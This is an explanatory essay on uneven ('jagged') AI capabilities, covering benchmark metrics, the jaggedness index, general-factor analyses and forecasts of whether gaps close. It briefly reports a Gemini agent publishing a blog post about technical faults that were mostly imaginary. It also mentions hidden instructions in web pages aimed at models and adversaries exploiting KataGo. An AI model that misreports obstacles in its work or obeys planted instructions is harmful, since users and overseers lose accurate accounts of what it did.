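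*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of each concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being one. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word did not rhyme.

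Even when models had defined a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at each of two other tasks, producing examples and editing. When asked yes-or-no questions that tested whether they could recognise examples, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would represent guessing, which gets half of such questions wrong.

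Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept, and then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. But in another test, where models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, some of which they had made wrong on purpose, o3-mini graded incorrectly about a third of the time, more often than GPT-4o. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected its own answer.

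The study has no human scores for comparison. The researchers gave examples of mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make, and the failed rhyme is a convincing example. Other questions leave more room for disagreement. For the psychological biases, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer key came from behavioural scientists' opinions. Two people who understand the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree about whether a stranger's post shows it. The failure rates probably include some questions of this kind, so they overstate how often the models misused a concept they could define.

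No one appears to have repeated the study with models from 2026, but a related split still turns up in programming. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) asked models to predict how a program would run and to change its input so that it would run differently. Many models succeeded at only one of these tasks. Some could change the input successfully without reliably predicting what the program would do, though a programmer would normally use the prediction to work out the change.

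### Average accuracy and consistency

Suppose a model solves 90 of the 100 problems on a benchmark. It might be able to solve those 90 in any version, or it might have a 90% chance of solving each version of every problem. The benchmark score would be about the same in both cases. But if each problem had ten versions, the first kind of model would solve all ten versions of 90 problems, while the second would do so for only about 35 (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

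If pᵢ is the share of versions of problem i that a model gets right, its average accuracy is the mean of the pᵢ. After the model has solved one version of a randomly chosen problem, the chance that it will solve another version of the same problem is

r = Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

Here r is 1 for the first model and 0.9 for the second. Measuring r requires several versions of each problem, and most benchmarks have only one.

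Part of the dispute over *GSM-Symbolic* comes from this difference. Długosz and colleagues tested whether average accuracy had fallen. In a reply to earlier critics, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be statistically significant on the critics' assumptions, but argued that the average was the wrong measure. They reasoned that a model that truly understands a problem should still solve it when only the names change, so r should be very close to 1. They showed that Gemma 2 9B fell short of this, solving some problems under one set of names and failing them under another. People also make careless mistakes, but Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed that these would be very rare on such simple problems. That is plausible for an adult with pen and paper, but they did not check it.

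Average scores are still informative. Wu and colleagues found that models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the altered version too, and that problems that were harder under the usual rule were also harder under the new one. So the third claim of the narrowness view is too strong if it means that success on one task doesn't help predict success on similar ones.

But a benchmark covers only the kinds of task that its makers thought to include. The Yale Review's 2026 essay describes an everyday failure: systems that summarise real books accurately can also write confident summaries of books that do not exist. The two requests look identical to the user, and a test of only real books would never reveal the problem. The essay gives no failure rates and does not name the models, so it is unclear how far the newest ones have overcome it. A high average is a good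 reason to expect a model to do well on similar tasks overall, but anyone who depends on one task still has to test that task, preferably in several versions.

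## Can a model be both general and uneven, and how is that measured?

A model can be both general and uneven, because the two descriptions come from different comparisons. When researchers compare many models with one another, the same ones tend to score higher on almost every test, so each seems to have a general level of ability. But a single model compared with people may be far ahead on one task and behind on the next.

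### The jaggedness index

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a single number for how uneven a model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call it the jaggedness index and suggest it partly as an aid to tracking safety risks. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. The result is a z-score. A z-score of +2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average.
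2. Cap extreme z-scores at a limit C, such as 3, so that one enormous lead does not swamp everything else.
3. Take the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across the tasks.

For N tasks with capped z-scores zᵢ and mean z̄, the index is

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

J is zero if the model is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task, so it measures unevenness regardless of ability. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the z-scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

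Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two tasks, AIME and ARC-AGI-1. AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students. In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

| Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
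|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = +1.99) | 14.25 (z = +2.29) |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = +0.47) |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. It is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is less jagged because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations in visual reasoning and only 0.3 in mathematics.

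### How far the index depends on its ingredients

Morris and colleagues meant the example as an illustration and left real measurements to later work. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and the choice of tasks is debatable. They suggest three kinds of task list: mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the work people give to models. The same model could have a different index on each list.

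The index depends just as much on which people the models are compared with. Students have to do well in earlier contests before they can sit AIME, so the human average in the example is high. Most adults would solve few or none of the questions, and if they were the comparison group, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, without any change in what either model can do.

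Tests also have ceilings. A model that got everything right would have a z-score of +2.50 in mathematics and +1.57 in visual reasoning, because people's scores on the two tests have different averages and spreads. Its index would be 0.47, so it would still count as slightly jagged.

Another problem is that the cap hides how far above people a peak lies. If a model went from 4 to 20 standard deviations above people on a task, its capped z-score would stay at 3 and the index would not change. If its weak spots improved a little at the same time, the index would fall, even though the gap between its best and worst tasks had grown.

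A score can also depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a newer test in the same series, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so the weakness in the Gemini 2.5 Pro example is a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

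### The general factor

The evidence that models have a general level of ability comes from a method psychologists developed for people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now often measure this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance between test-takers, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. These sums are called components. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). A component that dominates in this way is called a general factor.

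The same calculation works with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 models and eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a related method on 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and its general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

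Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. The predictions were accurate even though they relied on simpler benchmarks. This is more evidence against the narrowness view's third claim, because success on some tasks predicted success on quite different ones.

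The size of the general factor is harder to estimate. Some of it reflects release date, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2020 at nearly anything. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the differences between 19 models on five benchmarks. After he removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the figure was 77%. A general factor therefore remains even among models of similar age, at least in this small sample.

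Krakauer also suggested that the factor had weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the differences among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained for long reasoning. He acknowledged that four models are too few to establish a trend.

His other evidence of specialisation is weaker than it looks. When he subtracted the general factor from the scores, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But a model that is above its own overall level on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests of about equal weight and spread, the average will be about −0.25, or −1/(5 − 1), whatever the models are like. The pairs of tests that still went together are more informative. They were competition mathematics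 with graduate-level science, and school word problems with short programming tasks.

Other researchers have found less unity. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog cites this conflict as an example of what happens when the tests or the models are not varied enough. *ReLE* (2026) compared Chinese language models across 22 domains and found an average correlation of only about 0.26 between domains. With that average, a first component would explain at least 29% of the variance, since (1 + 21 × 0.26)/22 ≈ 0.29, but this minimum is much lower than the share the other studies found.

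In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a broader and more recent set of benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. These were mostly Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title.

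The post set out two explanations for the general factor. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The author took the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

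### How scores can rise together and stay uneven

A small invented example shows how a strong general factor can exist alongside jaggedness. The numbers are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Test-taker | Mathematics | Programming | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| Model C | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Average adult | 5 | 10 | 95 |

From model A to B, and again from B to C, scores rise by 30 points in mathematics, 25 in programming and 10 on the puzzles, so the three sets of scores are perfectly correlated. A single component would explain all the differences between the models, and anyone who knew a model's mathematics score could work out its other two.

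Yet all three models are very uneven compared with the adult. Model A is 20 points ahead in programming and 85 behind on the puzzles, a range of 105 points. Model C is 75 points ahead in mathematics and 65 behind on the puzzles, a range of 140. The models have become more uneven relative to the adult, but an analysis of the models alone would not show this because it ignores the last row of the table.

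### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the general factor to put models on one scale, even when they have taken different tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, borrows a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, or ECI, and is unrelated to the cap in the jaggedness index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from a large table of results, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

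Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI score of about 146 and Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 153. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so the formula predicts that the two models will score roughly 54% and 84% on it. Morris and colleagues listed their scores as 41% and 75%. Both models therefore did somewhat worse on the puzzles than their overall level would suggest, which could not be seen from the ECI alone.

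Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, a mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave these figures in September 2026:

| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
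|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra had the higher general score, but a buyer who wanted a model for programming might have preferred Claude Fable 5.1. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in such scores. The 90% interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 158 to 169. However, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software than their general scores implied, so the advantage in software is unlikely to be luck. The shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to a point or less for two models from early 2026.

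A model can get worse at something while improving overall. In its own tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office tasks, but presented it less well.

These scores compare models with other models, so they are a poor measure of jaggedness. If every model is bad at a task that people find easy, the formula gives the benchmark a high difficulty. The scale also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

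### Measuring models against people

The calculation can show jaggedness only if it includes human scores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human ability into ten areas, based on a leading psychological theory of intelligence, each worth up to 10 percentage points.

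| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled in two years, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories. The profile also became slightly more uneven. If we express each score as a percentage of its maximum, the standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from about 27 points to 31. In the Gemini example the spread fell from one model to the next, so whether models seem to be getting more even can depend on which abilities are tested. This scale has a cap too, so a model that far surpasses an educated adult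 in mathematics still gets 10.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the ten scores, because a high score in one area can then hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. The capability floor, the level a system reaches on even its weakest relevant tasks, would also be zero for both. Neither measure would show any progress between the two models, which seems too harsh if a user's work does not require the model to store new memories.

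*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, compared people with newer models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both, so the researchers estimated four abilities for each model and for each of nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

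By the end of August 2026, the best models were probably above all nine groups in scientific knowledge and reasoning. When working as agents on long tasks, they were about as good as a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average adult but below experts. The lead in science partly reflects the breadth of the questions, since a specialist in one field knows much less about the others. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs put the best models below the average adult on the puzzles. The fourth ability, answering older kinds of test question, was little use for comparison because nobody had given those tests to recent models.

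Another way to compare tasks is by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A model with the same horizon in every field would be even in this sense. In July 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared horizons on nine benchmarks and found that they differed by more than a hundredfold. The best models of the time had horizons of around an hour or longer on many tests of reasoning and programming, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen, possibly because the software that let them do so was poor. Horizons were growing exponentially in most of these fields.

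These differences are far larger than those between Epoch AI's sub-scores. When the ECI was launched, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rough conversion, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores would be a factor of about 2.3 in time horizon. METR's figures come from older models, but the contrast arises mainly because METR compared models with people, which made it clear when every model was weak in a field.

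### What one score means to a particular user

A benchmark score can also mislead someone who only wants to know how often a model will fail. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a problem of missing information. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at scattered points. Between two of these points it estimates the answer, and its expected error is largest in the middle of the gap. Users know roughly how good the system is overall but can't see where the gaps are.

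Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres, which are safe, and 8 metres, which sag. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A walker who can tolerate an average span of 6 metres should stay off this bridge, because the average span underfoot is longer than that, even though the engineer's average is 5. If the pylons were placed at random, the difference would be larger, and the average span underfoot would be twice the engineer's average.

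Gans uses the same picture to explain why larger models can still fail in surprising places. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the walker's average to 3.4. The bridge is now safe enough to use, but 80% of the walker's route is still over the longer spans. Warnings would also help. Someone who could see the long spans of the original bridge could keep to the short ones, just as a user could rely on a model for some tasks if it reliably signalled which answers were guesses.

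The gap between 5 and 6.8 arises only if the benchmark counts every span equally, whatever its length. Questions drawn at random from the user's own tasks would fall in the long spans as often as those tasks do, so the benchmark would give the right answer. Real benchmarks rarely use such a sample, because each organisation has its own mix of work.

This mismatch is the subject of a retitled version of the paper, Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. If task type i makes up a share uᵢ of a user's work and bᵢ of the benchmark, and the system's average loss on it is Lᵢ, then

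user's loss − benchmark loss = Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ) × Lᵢ

A user's error rate is higher than the benchmark's when their work leans more towards the tasks that the system handles worst. Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of letters and 30% of contract reviews. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its error rate would be 15.5%. It would be 27.1% at a law firm where 90% of the tasks are contract reviews and the rest are letters, and 3.9% at an office where those proportions are reversed.

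Gans recommends that providers publish results for each type of task, so that users can apply their own weights. The law firm and the office could then each calculate its own error rate from the same two numbers, which neither could do from the 15.5% figure.

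## Why are general models uneven, and do the gaps close?

General models are uneven largely because developers can train them far more cheaply on some tasks than on others. The models also process text and images and learn from experience differently from people, and they lack much of the knowledge that nobody has written down. Many of the best-known gaps of 2024 and 2025 have closed or narrowed, some within months. But almost all of these were in tasks with a clear right answer, and there is much less evidence of progress on work that only an expert can judge.

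### Rewards that a program can check

Mathematics and programming are full of verifiable tasks, in which a program can check the answer cheaply, for example by comparing a number or running some tests. In a December 2025 review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy described reinforcement learning on such tasks as the major new stage of training that year. In outline, it has four steps:

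1. The model makes several attempts at a problem and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks the final answers.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts, and less likely to reason as it did in the failed ones.
4. The developer repeats this with a great many problems.

Nobody has to show the model a good solution. Karpathy wrote that models trained this way learned by themselves to break a problem into steps and to go back when an approach failed.

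The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 1.6%, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Even a success gives rather little information. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the reward applies to the whole attempt, so a right answer also reinforces any mistakes made along the way.

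For many other tasks, no program can do the checking. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gave several examples in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk on why AI might stay uneven. A company may not know for years whether its strategy was a good one. Planning a child's summer is not intellectually demanding, but the parents have to weigh dates, reviews and which camps the child's friends are going to, and these are hard to turn into a score.

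OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra only partly fit this explanation. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, where automatic tests check the work, but only from 60.5% to 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, where another model grades the answers. Yet it also gained little on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, rising from 72.7% to 74.1%. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because a few points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another.

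Chess is a clearer exception. General models still play far worse than engines, even though a program can determine the winner of a game with certainty. A reliable way to check results lets developers train a skill cheaply, but they still have to decide to train it.

### What developers choose to train

Karpathy made a similar point in an April 2026 post that Willison quoted. He wrote that OpenAI's free voice mode would fumble very simple questions, while its most expensive coding product could work for an hour and restructure an entire code base. He said coding had progressed because programs can check the results, and because coding is worth so much to business customers that it gets most of the development team's attention.

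Willison added that the voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Some of the unevenness people notice therefore comes from differences between old and new models that the same company offers at the same time.

Karpathy (2026) suggested in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that GPT-4 may have improved at chess because OpenAI had put more chess into its training data, and that the improvement need not reflect general progress. He gave the talk in April 2026, had a language model write the summary, and posted it himself.

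OpenAI has confirmed part of this. In a December 2023 paper, its researchers wrote that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024) thought this explained why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024. But the passage he quoted does not give the number of games or compare GPT-4's data with GPT-3.5's, so we can't tell from it how much the games helped. They evidently did not make GPT-4 reliable, since it could not finish a game against Nicholas Carlini without making illegal moves.

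### Letters and pixels

Before a model receives text, software cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. One of OpenAI's systems, for example, cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers that don't list the letters, so it has to have learned each token's spelling from its training text. In 2024, several leading models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three.

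Models process pictures in a similar way. Many cut an image into small squares and convert each square into a list of numbers, which can lose fine detail such as exactly where two thin lines meet. Toner showed her audience a drawing of two lines and said that the best models of late 2024 struggled to tell whether the lines crossed once or twice. She thought her three-year-old could probably do this within a year, if not already. The same models correctly answered about half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science.

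Poor vision also limits what a model can do as an agent. Toner described the AI Village project, in which several models ran online shops. Gemini sold some merchandise and then wrote a blog post reporting technical faults, such as a "publish" button that did not respond. All but one of these faults were imaginary, as Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place.

Newer models are much better at interpreting images. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model locates items in screenshots of professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, where 1 is a perfect score, Astra scored 0.84 and Sol 0.19.

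### What models forget, and what nobody wrote down

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Whatever it works out during a task exists only in the text of that session, and the next session starts without it. Karpathy complained to Patel that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. Training the model on its own notes is not an easy remedy, because its writing is less varied than people's and repeated training on it reduces the variety further, a problem researchers call model collapse.

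ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a lack of memory can lower a model's score. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. With the standard software, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 17.5% this way on its low reasoning setting, and 98.0% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The gap was smaller on the maximum setting, but still large. The model and the games were the same, so the difference came from how much of its earlier work the model could use.

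Developers now add memory outside the model. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, Astra can keep notes through a long project and search earlier parts of the session for details missing from the notes. This helps a great deal within one project, but the model itself still learns nothing it can use in the next one.

Other knowledge never reaches the model. Toner described a colleague who manages CSET's finances within Georgetown and who must know how to use several awkward web portals, which guidance documents are out of date, who can grant an exception, and whether that person prefers email or a phone call. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's input, but no document contains all of this. Toner expected that even if someone built a system that could do the job at Georgetown, they would have to start again for the next university.

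Toner's second example was a senior scientist in the German laboratory where her husband, a chemist, once worked. In principle, he could have given advice over a video call, so his job would count as "cognitive" under the common definition, work that a person can do remotely. But his advice drew on 40 or 50 years of building and repairing equipment by hand. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, and there is less evidence for this cause than for the others. A model might do better than Toner expects if laboratories recorded more of what they do.

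Toner also pointed out that some users have opponents. A scientist can use a model without anyone trying to trick it, but a company that lets a model read web pages has to worry about hidden instructions in them, and an army faces an enemy with reason to mislead its systems. A model may therefore be reliable enough for one user but not for another, even when the task is the same. In Go, for example, an opponent can exploit KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups.

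### How the best-known gaps changed

Letter counting improved once models began to reason at length before answering. A model that first spells out "strawberry" letter by letter gives each letter its own token, and can then count them. This improvement was a by-product of general training in reasoning, though developers also had good reason to add examples once the strawberry question became famous. It was patchy at first. In August 2025, the sociologist Kieran Healy posted a conversation in which the newly released GPT-5 kept answering that "blueberry" had three b's. At the time, ChatGPT sent many simple questions to a version of GPT-5 that answered without writing out its reasoning.

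François Chollet published the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could work out new rules from a few examples. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained that version on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, so its score came from both better general reasoning and targeted practice. Reasoning models initially scored below 10% on a second set, published in March 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% on it in July 2026.

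ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9% on 3 September. OpenAI's table listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, but the company estimated that Sol would have scored around 30% with the software it used for Astra, so the table makes the improvement look larger than it was. OpenAI also wrote that its changes to that software did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open whether Astra had practised on similar games during training. Astra can't simply have memorised the solutions, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it used for this score.

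Astra's method also looks fairly general. In its notes, it turned each game into a compact code of objects, positions and planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run programs in a separate test, it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it first wrote a program to find a route, then others to fight and to predict where the patrols would go. On average, it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

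Clock reading has lagged behind. In September 2025, the best model on a benchmark called ClockBench read 13% of the clock faces correctly, while people read 89%. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best model at about 50% and people at about 90%. Those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which reads screens and sheet music much better than they do, so the 50% figure probably understates what the leading models can do now.

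| Weak spot | Earlier result | Later result | General progress or targeted training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Frequent errors in 2024 | Mostly solved by reasoning models | Mainly general |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Both, at least for o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 10% (early 2025) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 30% (GPT-5.6 Sol, estimate) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | Unknown, but the method looks general |
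| Reading clocks | 13% (September 2025) | About 50% (early 2026) | Unknown |
| Finding items on a screen | 76.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 92.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | Probably targeted, as OpenAI concentrated on computer use |

Models took more than five years to beat the first ARC-AGI set, about 16 months to beat the second and six months to beat the third. This is good evidence that gaps of this kind now close quickly. It is weaker evidence that unevenness is disappearing, because each time the designers looked for another task that people found easy and models did not, they found one. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as enough to make it a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

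### Will the unevenness last?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Toner discussed a version of his best-known chart, which shows the computing power behind successive models rising over time. Its right-hand side compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. A straight line then continues up to an automated AI researcher or engineer. She called the chart the clearest example of someone expecting today's unevenness to go away.

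Aschenbrenner knew that the models of 2024 had serious weaknesses. He thought they were "hobbled" by limits such as having no long-term memory and being unable to use a computer, and that developers would remove these limits one by one. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company like a new employee, without the company having to reorganise its work.

Developers have since made progress on several of the obstacles he named. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work.

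The school ages on the chart are also misleading. They work as a scale for children because a child's abilities tend to develop together. The models of 2024 could answer half of the questions on GPQA but could not tell whether two lines cross, which any student with that score could do.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) argues that extrapolating from benchmarks also overstates the length of task that AI can complete in real work. He compared forecasts based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from internal work, all at an 80% success rate. The forecast lengths were 33 times those reported by OpenAI and 41 times those reported by Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because real assignments are messier than benchmark tasks and the companies measure task length differently,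 but differences this large are hard to explain by measurement alone.

Aschenbrenner's view would gain support if new weak spots became hard to find, even for groups like ARC Prize that search for them. It would also gain support if a model took over an unfamiliar office job, such as managing grants at Georgetown, with no more preparation than a new employee gets.

Toner thinks AI may keep improving and stay bad at some important things for a long time. She also thinks it could still surpass people at nearly everything in the long run and be very disruptive well before then. She compared the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will even out in the end, but for a long time the box is full of swirls, and what happens to a drop depends on which swirl it is in. She wanted people to pay more attention to the order in which AI abilities arrive and the time between them.

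She allows for both outcomes in the long run, so a weak spot that closes next year would not refute her. Her expectations about the next several years are easier to test. She thought workplaces would change radically before anyone could buy a drop-in AI worker, that companies able to reorganise around AI would gain a large advantage, and that people and AI working together might outperform AI alone for a long time. She would be wrong if drop-in workers arrived before workplaces changed radically, or if human help soon stopped improving results in most fields.

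A third view is that the gap is between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on the two. They also think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the models improve, which would delay the effects of AI even if the chasm closed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) acknowledges that their general outlook could be wrong if the trend broke suddenly, for instance because AI began to improve itself.

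Their main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

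The agents' main failing was poor judgement about what to do next. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had been told to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly added caveats to their papers when they should have changed direction, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation for their poor judgement.

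Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

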